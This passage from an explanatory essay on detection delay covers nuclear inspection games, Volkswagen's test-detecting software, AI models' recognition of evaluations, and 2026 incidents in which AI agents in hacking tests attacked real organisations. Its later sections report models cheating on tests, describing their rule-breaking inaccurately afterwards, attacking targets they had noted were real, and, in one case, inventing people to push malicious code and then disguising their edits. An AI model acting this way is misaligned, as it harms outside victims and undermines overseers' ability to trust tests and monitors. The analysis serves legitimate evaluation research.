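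An inspector needs only a modest choice of dates to achieve surprise. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, calculated the expected delay when the inspector chooses from a limited number of evenly spaced dates. The delay is 0.46 of the period with three possible dates, 0.39 with 12, and 0.371 with 100, just above the limit of 1/e (about 0.368).

Diamond also solved the game for any number of inspections. With two visits, the expected delay before detection is 1 ÷ (e(e − 1)), or about 0.21 years. Two evenly spaced visits give 0.33 years if the violator knows the dates and plans around them, and 0.17 years if violations start at random. Diamond's two-visit schedule averages about 0.19 years against random starts, so guarding against a strategic violator adds about 9 days to the average delay, half as much as with one visit.

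### When the violator can see the inspector

In Diamond's model, the violator must choose when to start without knowing whether an inspection has already taken place. This assumption suits hidden instruments or remote surveillance better than visiting inspectors, whom the violator would see. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyses a sequential version in which the violator can wait for an inspection before deciding when to start.

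With one visit a year, surprise has no benefit if the violator can wait for the inspector to leave before starting. Let *m* be the average date of the visit, measured in years from 1 January. A violator who starts on 1 January expects a delay of *m*, while one who waits expects 1 − *m*. These add up to 1, so at least one is half a year or more, however the inspector randomises the date. A visit fixed at mid-year makes both delays exactly half a year. Avenhaus and Krieger likewise find that fixed dates are optimal in their continuous-time games where the violator can wait and decide again after each inspection.

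An average delay is also the wrong measure if the violator needs a fixed time to finish. Suppose a country needs one month to make its bomb parts. The year-end check covers December, but a single earlier visit can catch a violation in time in only one of the other 11 months. If the country chooses among those months at random, the inspector has a 1 in 11 chance of catching it. Eleven monthly visits would catch it every time. This is why the agency ties the interval between inspections to the conversion time and cannot rely on surprise alone. But a country that needed two weeks and knew the dates could still finish between monthly visits, so random inspections at short notice remain useful.

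### Large thefts and small ones

So far we have assumed that the inspector always recognises a violation on arrival. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error, so the amount in the records never exactly matches the amount measured on site. Inspectors have to decide when a discrepancy is too large to be due to chance.

If they raise the alarm too readily, they will accuse honest operators. The statistician Gary Lorden worked out in 1971, in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, how quickly anyone can notice a change in noisy data for a given rate of false alarms. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

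ln(mean time between false alarms) ÷ information per observation.

The information measures how strongly, on average, each observation after the change favours "something has changed" over "nothing has changed". If measurement errors are normally distributed, a shift of δ standard deviations gives δ²/2 of information per observation.

A simple procedure comes close to this limit. To detect a suspected shift of one standard deviation, the inspector takes each day's discrepancy in standard deviations, subtracts 0.5, and adds the result to a running total. Whenever the total falls below zero, the inspector resets it to zero. If nothing is wrong, the daily additions average −0.5 and the total stays low. After a shift of that size, they average +0.5 and the total climbs until it reaches the alarm level.

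Suppose the inspector accepts one false alarm per 1,000 days. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so a shift of one standard deviation takes about 6.9 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 14 days to notice. A shift half as large carries a quarter of the information, so it takes about 6.9 ÷ 0.125 ≈ 55 days. The rule is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. A closer calculation for this procedure gives about 10 and 31 days, so the smaller shift still takes about three times as long to notice. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about five days for the larger shift, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms.

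The same arithmetic fits the CFC-11 case quite well. New emissions slowed the yearly decline by about 0.5 parts per trillion, against normal variation of about 0.3. If scientists accepted one false alarm a century, the rule would give a delay of about three years, even if they analysed the data promptly and the producers did nothing to disguise the gas.

A thief can choose how much material to take at a time. The IAEA's glossary distinguishes *abrupt diversion*, in which someone removes a significant quantity all at once, from *protracted diversion*, in which someone removes it in small amounts over the period between full inventories. If a plant's daily accounts have an error of 200 grams of plutonium, a single theft of 8 kg is 40 times the error, and the next measurement will reveal it. The delay in detecting an abrupt diversion like this depends almost entirely on when someone next measures.

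A thief who takes 200 grams a day shifts the accounts by one standard deviation. By Lorden's rule, the alarm comes after 14 days, with about 2.8 kg stolen. At 100 grams a day, it comes after 55 days, with 5.5 kg stolen. The closer calculation gives about 2.1 and 3.1 kg. Under both calculations, the slower thief steals more before the alarm but takes longer to do it. More frequent visits help little if each one adds little new information. By Lorden's rule, halving the measurement error would cut the delay to about a quarter.

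These calculations assume that the errors are independent from day to day and that the thief cannot influence them. An operator who falsifies the figures for waste or production can make the discrepancy disappear. No statistical test of those figures will then find the theft, so inspectors need their own measurements.

### Deterrence

Early detection can also persuade a would-be violator not to start. Suppose that a violation is worth *d* for each year it goes unnoticed and that being caught costs *b*. Avenhaus and Krieger use payoffs of this form. Violating is then worthwhile only if

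*d* × expected delay > *b*.

If the inspector comes only at the end of the year, a violator can expect a full year's gain, so the penalty must outweigh that gain to deter anyone. A known visit at mid-year lowers this threshold to half a year's gain, and Diamond's secret date lowers it to 0.37 of a year's gain. Inspectors can therefore prevent violations without ever finding one. Avenhaus and Krieger call an inspection system effective if obeying the rules is the inspected party's best choice, not if it catches many offenders. The IAEA lists deterrence among its objectives, although its glossary describes the effect as "essentially non-quantifiable".

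Anyone facing an intelligent opponent has at least one advantage over an epidemiologist, because the opponent can be deterred. Neither *b* nor the inspection schedule affects what a prion does, and testing for chlamydia and malaria even favoured the variants that the tests missed. The people behind a natural hazard may also respond to penalties, as the foam producers seem to have done once investigators had exposed them.

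An inspector can strengthen deterrence by publicly committing to an inspection method. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, studied inspections over time in which false alarms can occur. The inspector is the one who can credibly announce a plan, since a violator can hardly announce that he will cheat. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that, when false alarms are possible, announcing how the inspections will work may lead an operator who would otherwise have cheated to comply. Without false alarms, the announcement usually makes no difference.

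Once a violation has begun, the violator already faces the penalty, so a heavy penalty becomes a reason to keep hiding. Keystone's managers were in this position, and fines for inaccurate reports in 1998 did not make them reveal the losses. Inspections also will not deter a government that values a bomb more than it fears any sanction, or one that expects the bomb to protect it from sanctions. With such governments, early detection helps only if other governments still have time to act.

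### Iran since June 2025

All these schedules assume that inspectors can get in. Israel and the United States bombed several of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors return to those sites since. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, a report that the IAEA (2026) sent to its board in June 2026, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the bombing began. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60 per cent, this stock contains

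440.9 × 0.6 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235,

or about 10.6 significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* gives the corresponding figure of ten weapons, if Iran enriched the uranium further. The stock is a pure uranium compound, for which the glossary gives a conversion time of one to three weeks. By 13 November 2026, when the agency circulated its latest report, inspectors had been unable to check it for 17 months.

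WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported in February 2026 that Iran had still given inspectors access to facilities unaffected by the 2025 attacks. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the agency stopped its work. Since then it has inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently in September. Its reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, far below weapons grade.

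Elsewhere the agency relies on commercial satellite images. These showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and activity at the enrichment sites of Natanz and Fordow, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Such images cannot show what a vehicle is carrying.

The agency therefore cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran now has, where it is, or whether enrichment continues. It also lacks a current count of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because in February 2021 inspectors lost access to the workshops that make them. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in the same month, and the agency says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities until Iran applies the protocol again. Even with renewed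 access to every declared site, inspectors could miss undeclared work, as they did in Iraq before 1991.

On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

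It is unclear how much of this is concealment. The Associated Press reports that Iran openly refuses to discuss inspections while the United States threatens further attacks, but says it intends to resume its obligations when conditions permit. The agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but maintains that Iran may not suspend the agreement. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November. The glossary lists obstructing inspectors as a method of concealment. But a government with no plan to build a weapon might also refuse to reveal where its uranium was if it feared another bombing.

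Iran's refusal is therefore weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the armed guards at Keystone, where examiners posed no military threat. If Iran has diverted material, the delay in detecting it could already be many times the conversion time. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme, presumably hoping an insider will reveal what inspectors cannot see.

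## Systems that recognise a test: Volkswagen's diesels and AI models

Even inspectors with full access can be misled if what they inspect behaves differently during the inspection. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls only during the tests, so the cars passed for years.

### Software that recognised the laboratory

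American limits on nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog, became much stricter for cars of model year 2007. To sell a car, a manufacturer had to show in a laboratory test that the car met the limits. In the test, the wheels turn on rollers while the car follows a fixed sequence of speeds. The main sequence lasts 31 minutes and covers 17.8 km at an average of 34 km/h. Regulators publish this sequence, and it is the same for every car.

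Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for this market in 2006. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised they could not both meet the limit and attract enough buyers, so they wrote software that recognised the published sequence. The car ran in a mode that met the limit during a test, but on the road it switched to another mode and emitted up to 40 times the limit.

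The rules also relied on manufacturers' disclosures, which had to describe and justify every feature that changed the emissions controls in response to speed, temperature or anything else, and Volkswagen left this one out. In its plea agreement with the Justice Department, the company accepted that its employees had conspired to deceive regulators and customers from about May 2006 to November 2015.

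The software sometimes mistook ordinary driving for a test. In 2012 some cars developed hardware faults, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. The engineers made the cars start in road mode and switch only when the software detected a test. They also had it check the angle of the steering wheel, because the wheel stays still when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen added the change to cars already on the road through software updates, and told regulators and customers that the updates would improve durability and emissions.

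### Three cars on Californian roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in normal driving. The university received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Its researchers rented two cars, got a third from a private owner, checked all three for faults and fitted them with portable instruments that sampled the exhaust (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*).

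They drove each car on five routes. One was mostly motorway, between Ontario and central Los Angeles. Three ran through the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and the fifth climbed about 1,000 metres into the mountains and came back. Cars A and B were also tested on rollers at the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator. The limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

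| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not part of these laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain route |

Car A therefore emitted between 30 and 70 times as much per kilometre on the road as it had in the laboratory. Its emissions should have been lower on the road, because the engine was already warm, while the laboratory sequence includes a cold start. The Los Angeles city route followed, with small changes, the streets that regulators had used to develop the laboratory sequence, but Car A emitted at least 15 times the limit there.

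Thompson and colleagues did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

These results did not prove that anyone had cheated, because an honest manufacturer's car could perform badly outside the laboratory. Car C had also gone far over the limit in the mountains. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, but met it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Engineers already knew that Car B's type of exhaust treatment works poorly in slow traffic, and European researchers had found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the legal limit on the road.

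### A year and a half of explanations

Volkswagen used that possibility. The fullest account of what it told regulators is in the January 2017 indictment of six executives and employees, available as Equipo Nizkor's *Text of the Second Superseding Indictment charging six VW executives and employees* (2017). The indictment contains allegations, but the company pleaded guilty to the scheme as a whole.

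Some Volkswagen employees learned of the university's results in March 2014. The next month, one of them reported by email that some presenters of the study suspected that the cars recognised the test rollers. The suspicion was correct, but it was not enough for the regulators to act on. California tested the cars again and asked increasingly specific questions. In October 2014 Volkswagen's representatives blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and in August 2015 they were still citing "irregularities" and "abnormalities".

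By then the regulators were threatening not to approve the 2016 models. On 19 August an employee disobeyed instructions from management and told Californian officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers than on the road. A Volkswagen executive formally admitted the cheating on 3 September. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation on 18 September, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

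Sales had begun in July 2008, so the detection delay was just over seven years. None of it was passive, because the gases left the exhaust pipe as soon as someone drove the car. For the first five years and eight months, the delay was both adversarial and measurement delay. Volkswagen was hiding the emissions, and American rules already required heavy trucks, but not cars, to meet limits on the road. For the last year and a half, regulators knew about the high emissions but not their cause, and the delay was almost entirely adversarial.

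More laboratory tests would not have shortened the delay, because each run would have given the software the same cue. Thompson and colleagues report two runs of car A and three of car B on the official sequence at California's laboratory, and both cars averaged well below the limit. Driving the cars outside the laboratory removed the cue.

At the time, the European Commission was considering whether to test cars on the road or to keep testing them in the laboratory with a random sequence of speeds. A random sequence would have worked against software that recognised only the published one. It might have failed against the updated software, because the steering wheel still doesn't turn in a laboratory test. A car can pass a road test only if it is clean in ordinary traffic, which was the purpose of the law. Volkswagen's civil settlement with the EPA requires the company to test its cars with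 the kind of portable instruments that exposed it.

### The Lance Armstrong problem

In Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares tests of AI to tests that someone is trying to beat. He wishes AI safety were like car safety, where a test crash gives a fairly good idea of what a real crash would do, and he describes several reasons why it may not be. He names one of them after the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times while officials were disqualifying many of his rivals for doping. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had doped throughout his career and concealed it with unusual skill.

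Suppose developers notice that an AI system sometimes deceives them, change its training, and then find fewer cases of deception. Karnofsky gives three possible explanations. The system may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would be caught, so that it now deceives only when it wouldn't be. All three produce the same improvement in test results. He thinks the third might even be useful if developers could audit systems in real use often enough that they would usually catch deception.

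Karnofsky discusses Volkswagen under a separate heading, the "King Lear problem", named after the king who judged his daughters by how they behaved while he still had power over them. An AI system might behave well while people can shut it down, and differently once they can't. Karnofsky says he knows little about the Volkswagen case, but guesses that regulators caught the company because they could test cars on the road and understand the cheating software. He argues that neither ability would help much with AI, because nobody should give a system a real opportunity to take power to see what it does, and people do not understand its inner workings well.

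He is right about the road tests. His second guess doesn't fit the indictment, according to which regulators learned about the software from a Volkswagen employee rather than working it out themselves. This somewhat strengthens his argument, because even a mechanism that engineers had written deliberately and could have explained quickly stayed hidden for a year and a half after measurements exposed its effects.

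The comparison applies to present AI models only if they can tell a test from real use and behave differently when they do. Experiments can measure both.

### How well models recognise a test

A model's ability to tell a test from real use is called *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 language models, systems that read and write text. They collected 746 *transcripts*, records of what a model wrote and did. Tests produced 413 of them, and the other 333 came from real use, such as chatbot conversations and coding sessions with AI assistants. Each model read the transcripts and answered questions about them, for example whether the exchange served a practical need or was meant to measure the model's performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

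The researchers found that a question could work well on one model and no better than chance on another. They therefore put together 20 questions, four from an earlier study, and used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best combination of up to five questions for each model.

Each model's result is given as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the best was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Among the commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest. All three companies have released stronger models since, so the best systems now would probably score above 0.89.

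Models might do well partly by recognising one another's style. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, all six rated the sessions written by one of Anthropic's models as the most natural. Which model had written a transcript explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores; ideally, it would explain none. A statistical correction brought the results closer to those from transcripts written by the judge's own family of models.

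In the same comparison, real sessions scored about 0.5 on average, so the models mistook real work for a test about half the time. The comparison used only two questions, and the selected questions may work better. But at that error rate, a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would also behave well in much of its real work, like the Volkswagens that stayed in test mode on the road.

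### What imperfect recognition would allow

How much would an AUROC of 0.89 help a model that misbehaved only when it judged a task to be real? As a rough model, suppose that the scores of tests and of real tasks follow two normal curves of equal width, whose averages are *d* standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(*d* ÷ √2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. An AUROC of 0.89 gives *d* ≈ 1.73. If the model sets its threshold so that it mistakes only 1 per cent of tests for real tasks, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations from the average test. The share of real tasks beyond it is

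Φ(1.73 − 2.33) ≈ 28%.

The same calculation for other values gives:

| AUROC | Real tasks open to misbehaviour if 1% of tests expose it | If 0.1% of tests expose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 9% | 2% |
| 0.89 | 28% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |

A model with a recognition score of 0.89 could misbehave in more than a quarter of its real tasks but in only one test out of 100. Evaluators who ran 300 independent tests would still have a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. If the score rose to 0.99, the model could misbehave in most of its real tasks with the same chance of being caught in those 300 tests.

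The 95 per cent figure would not hold if all 300 tests shared a cue that gave them away, as the laboratory tests of Volkswagen's cars did. It also depends on evaluators noticing the misbehaviour when it occurs. *EvalDetectBench* does not show that any model follows such a strategy.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, and treat the results as an upper bound on how well models would recognise a test unprompted. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether models identify tests without being asked, or whether doing so changes their behaviour. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly, which neither they nor anyone before them had tested.

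### What models represent and what they write

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined what happens inside models instead of asking them. They studied six models whose developers have published the full set of internal numbers, so anyone can run and examine them. As a model reads, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text. The researchers gave each model 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair resembled "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They used the average difference between the two sets of activations as a direction, and could then measure how far any new prompt's activations lay along it.

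They tried this on real users' messages and on questions from a standard honesty test. In all six models, at least one layer separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7. Some other layers performed at chance or below.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each model to questions from the honesty test, and had another AI system score how far each answer showed awareness of being tested. For every model, at least 93.9 per cent of answers showed none. The internal signal also did little to predict which answers would mention a test. For most models, its correlation was no stronger than that of a direction chosen at random.

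So a model may distinguish tests from real use internally even if its output never mentions being tested. The internal signal is harder to interpret, because exam questions also differ from ordinary messages in tone, length and subject, and the direction may partly reflect those differences. The researchers found that random directions separated the prompts less well, but this does not rule out that the direction tracks how formal a prompt is.

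Some models do mention tests often. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of tests where the model remarked on being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to say whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model said so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Unlike Keystone's auditor, which approved the accounts despite having reason to doubt its evidence, this evaluator withheld its opinion and so at least let the developer and the public know that the question was still open.

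### Cheating that the record shows

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which examines how models break the rules in tests of hacking ability. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of letters and numbers in a simulated computer network, within stated limits. AISI counts it as cheating if the model does something the rules forbid or goes outside the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. Common examples were searching the internet for the solution, attacking a machine that was not the target, and probing the testing software for the answer.

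Another AI system, the monitor, read the full record of each run, including the model's written reasoning where AISI had access to it, and marked any attempt to cheat. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives and tested it on cases they had found by hand. It can still miss some attempts, so they treat the cheating rates they measured as lower bounds.

Every model AISI tested tried to cheat some of the time, although nobody had told it to. AISI names five, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than less capable ones, and AISI suspects that the details of each company's training matter more than ability.

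Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal cheating. They did not consistently acknowledge what they had tried, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, often didn't mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action in question. In other cases, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it.

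AISI uses the word "cheating" for actions that break a rule, without implying that the models meant to deceive anyone. A model can break a rule because it has misread it. Many of the models that admitted an action described it as permitted, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. A person who falsely denies having just broken a rule is usually lying, but a language model's false denial could also be a bad summary of a long record.

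These models misbehaved during the test, which is almost the reverse of what Volkswagen's cars did, behaving well in the test and badly outside it. Li and colleagues point out that a model that recognises a test may behave worse if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. Evaluation awareness could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

The models' actions were also recorded in transcripts. AISI says that its staff read transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, and that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in those results. Like statistics on detected fraud, that statement leaves out any cases nobody found. But if a transcript recorded the cheating, any delay in finding it would be measurement delay, because it would depend on how soon somebody, or a good enough monitor, read the transcript.

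### Lessons from chimpanzees

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at AISI, warn in *Lessons from a Chimp* against reading too much into such experiments. They compare research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water" and "bird" near a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have made one sign for the water and another for the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied films of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that much of the signing followed prompts from the teachers.

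Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on scheming. They say researchers attribute human motives too readily, rely on striking anecdotes and lack a clear theory of what they are testing. They want definite hypotheses, proper control conditions and more careful language.

A model can recognise a test without hiding anything. Most students know when they are sitting an exam, and the honest ones don't behave differently because of it. Many standard tests look like tests to people, so a system trained on a vast amount of human writing would probably recognise them too. A model that writes "this is probably a test" where its evaluators can read it is also giving them useful information, which a competent deceiver would be unlikely to do.

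Much of this criticism still holds after the experiments of 2026. *EvalDetectBench* measured an ability, and Heidari and colleagues measured an internal difference and how rarely models mention tests. Neither found a model concealing a goal. The charge of relying on anecdotes is weaker against AISI's study, which applied one definition to whole sets of runs. The study describes one extreme case, in which a model facing an impossible task tried to break into the testing system from outside and set off an alarm. Its general findings don't depend on that case, but they don't establish a motive either.

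The Volkswagen road tests were convincing because the same car went through both conditions. The closest equivalent for AI models is in earlier work that Li and colleagues cite. Several research groups strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested, and the models' behaviour on safety tests changed. This suggests that the tests were partly measuring how models behave when they take a situation for a test. The change in behaviour is still not evidence of intent, and changing a model's activations can disturb other things too.

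Intent matters less to anyone relying on a test than the sceptical argument implies. The software in the cars had no intentions of its own, but the results were still misleading. A test gives false reassurance if a system behaves differently when tested, whatever the reason.

Intent matters more after the test changes. Volkswagen's engineers noticed where their software was failing and added the steering-wheel check. A model that only reacts to the style of exam questions should stop reacting when evaluators write more natural ones, and nothing would lead it to look for a new cue. None of these experiments showed a model changing its methods to keep up with its evaluators, as Wiener's Manichaean devil would.

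### A behaviour that nobody wrote

At Volkswagen, people decided that the cars should cheat, and their decision left evidence. The indictment cites a request for the software change, arguments at meetings and a presentation that one manager said should "never" be shown anywhere. Colleagues objected, and one employee eventually revealed the cheating.

A model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, so there may be no document that reveals the ability and nobody who could confess. Heidari and colleagues examined one family of models at successive stages of training. The models already distinguished tests from real use internally after the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. This distinction became clearer when developers trained the models on examples of good answers, and then stayed about the same in later stages. Training against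 visible misbehaviour can also select for less visible misbehaviour, much as the Swedish chlamydia tests favoured the variant they missed.

Inspectors of AI also have some advantages. They can copy a model and run the same task a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, to find out which cue affects its behaviour. Unless someone gives the copies a shared memory, no copy has information from the others' tests, so a model cannot learn the inspectors' habits during testing the way a bank manager learns them over several years. It could still learn them in training if the training texts describe the tests.

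Inspectors can also replay real work. Li and colleagues discuss a method from researchers at OpenAI, who take a genuine conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. The situation is then almost entirely real, but some cues remain. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages, the style of the model that had written the original replies still affected the scores.

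Evaluators can look inside an AI model, an advantage with no real equivalent in the earlier cases. If Heidari and colleagues' direction does represent being tested, evaluators could monitor it during a test and give less weight to a good result when the signal is strong. They could also push the model along it. When Heidari and colleagues pushed four models towards "test", three became more likely to write about being tested. Pushing the other way did not consistently make the models less likely to do so, perhaps because they rarely did anyway. Pushing too hard broke the models, and one began returning empty answers.

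Anthropic has changed such signals in its own models. Li and colleagues cite its reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the evidence that changing these signals affects safety-relevant behaviour.

Such methods require access to the model's internal numbers, which the companies with the strongest commercial models do not publish. Li and colleagues built their benchmark to work without that access. An outside evaluator who wants to know what a model represents during a test usually has to ask the developer to grant access or run the check for them.

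## AI incidents of 2026: how long each went unnoticed, and why

In 2026, several AI models that were supposed to attack practice targets attacked real companies and people instead. The testers kept transcripts, so we can work out roughly how long each incident went unnoticed and why.

All the incidents happened during tests of hacking ability like those in AISI's study of cheating. The model being tested is an *agent*, which works through a long task on its own. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for hacking, to measure everything it can do.

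| Who ran the test | Start | First signal | Recognised | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one incident | January | The model tried to abandon its task | August | 9 September |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April or later | Outside security software removed a malicious file | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 8 July | Warning signs in May and June | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| AISI | 25 July | An outsider challenged an agent's code | 28 July | 4 August |

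Anthropic's January incident went undetected for six to eight months, and the oldest of its other three for about three to four months. The delay was 11 or 12 days at OpenAI, counting from 8 July, and about three days at AISI. An intrusion immediately leaves traces that anyone looking in the right place can find, so none of these delays came from waiting for evidence to appear.

### Records that nobody had read

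*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, and only because OpenAI had disclosed an intrusion of its own on 21 July. By the next day, 24 July, staff had found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew about the error.

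Almost the whole delay was measurement delay, since it took a day to find what had gone unnoticed for months. The transcripts were complete, and some were explicit. In the four runs that hit the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the target was real and kept attacking it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why nobody had read this. The company watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its earlier work on monitoring had overlooked tests, especially those built by outside partners. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If reviewers had read a random 1 per cent of the 141,006 runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

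1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%.

Reading 10 per cent would have raised it to 47 per cent.

The victims did not raise the alarm either. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious file to a public software library, which removed it automatically after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run the file. The removal was a sign that something was wrong, but presumably nobody at the library could tell that the file came from a test at an AI company.

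The July review missed the fourth incident because its search did not find all the runs with internet access. Staff found the incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried and failed to abandon its task, then broken into outsiders' systems.

Anthropic then ran a much wider search, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for a closer reading. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic found no attempt by any of the models to conceal what they had done.

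### Taking a model at its word

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The prompts had described a simulation, so the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. The main evidence for this was that the models had written in their chain of thought that they believed the systems were part of it.

By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. It now described two forms of misalignment, recklessness and biased reasoning. In biased reasoning, a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

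Mythos 5 was the worst case. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results it had received during its run, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely than the original to read them as signs of a real system. The researchers also restarted the run from various points with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

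As with Volkswagen's emissions, recognising the cause took longer than recognising the problem. Anthropic knew about the first three intrusions on 24 July but did not say publicly until 31 August, and then only provisionally, that misalignment had contributed.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents found in July. New monitors that watch a run and can block actions catch such behaviour reliably. However, a monitor that reads the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident even if it had read every transcript, because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

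Under the definitions used here, that failure would cause measurement delay rather than adversarial delay, provided that Mythos 5 did not write its reasoning to mislead anyone. A sincere mistake can mislead people as much as a lie can. For example, British officials seem to have believed their own reassurances that beef was safe, and shoppers kept eating it.

Two findings leave some doubt about whether the mistake was sincere. Mythos 5 more readily acknowledged possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Analysis of its activations also suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Neither finding establishes that the model was hiding anything during the run, because Anthropic calls the activation evidence weak and the acknowledgements came in response to questions asked afterwards.

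### A disguise that raised the alarm

The AISI case involved deliberate concealment, though it doesn't seem to have been directed at AISI. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models, which had internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

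In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

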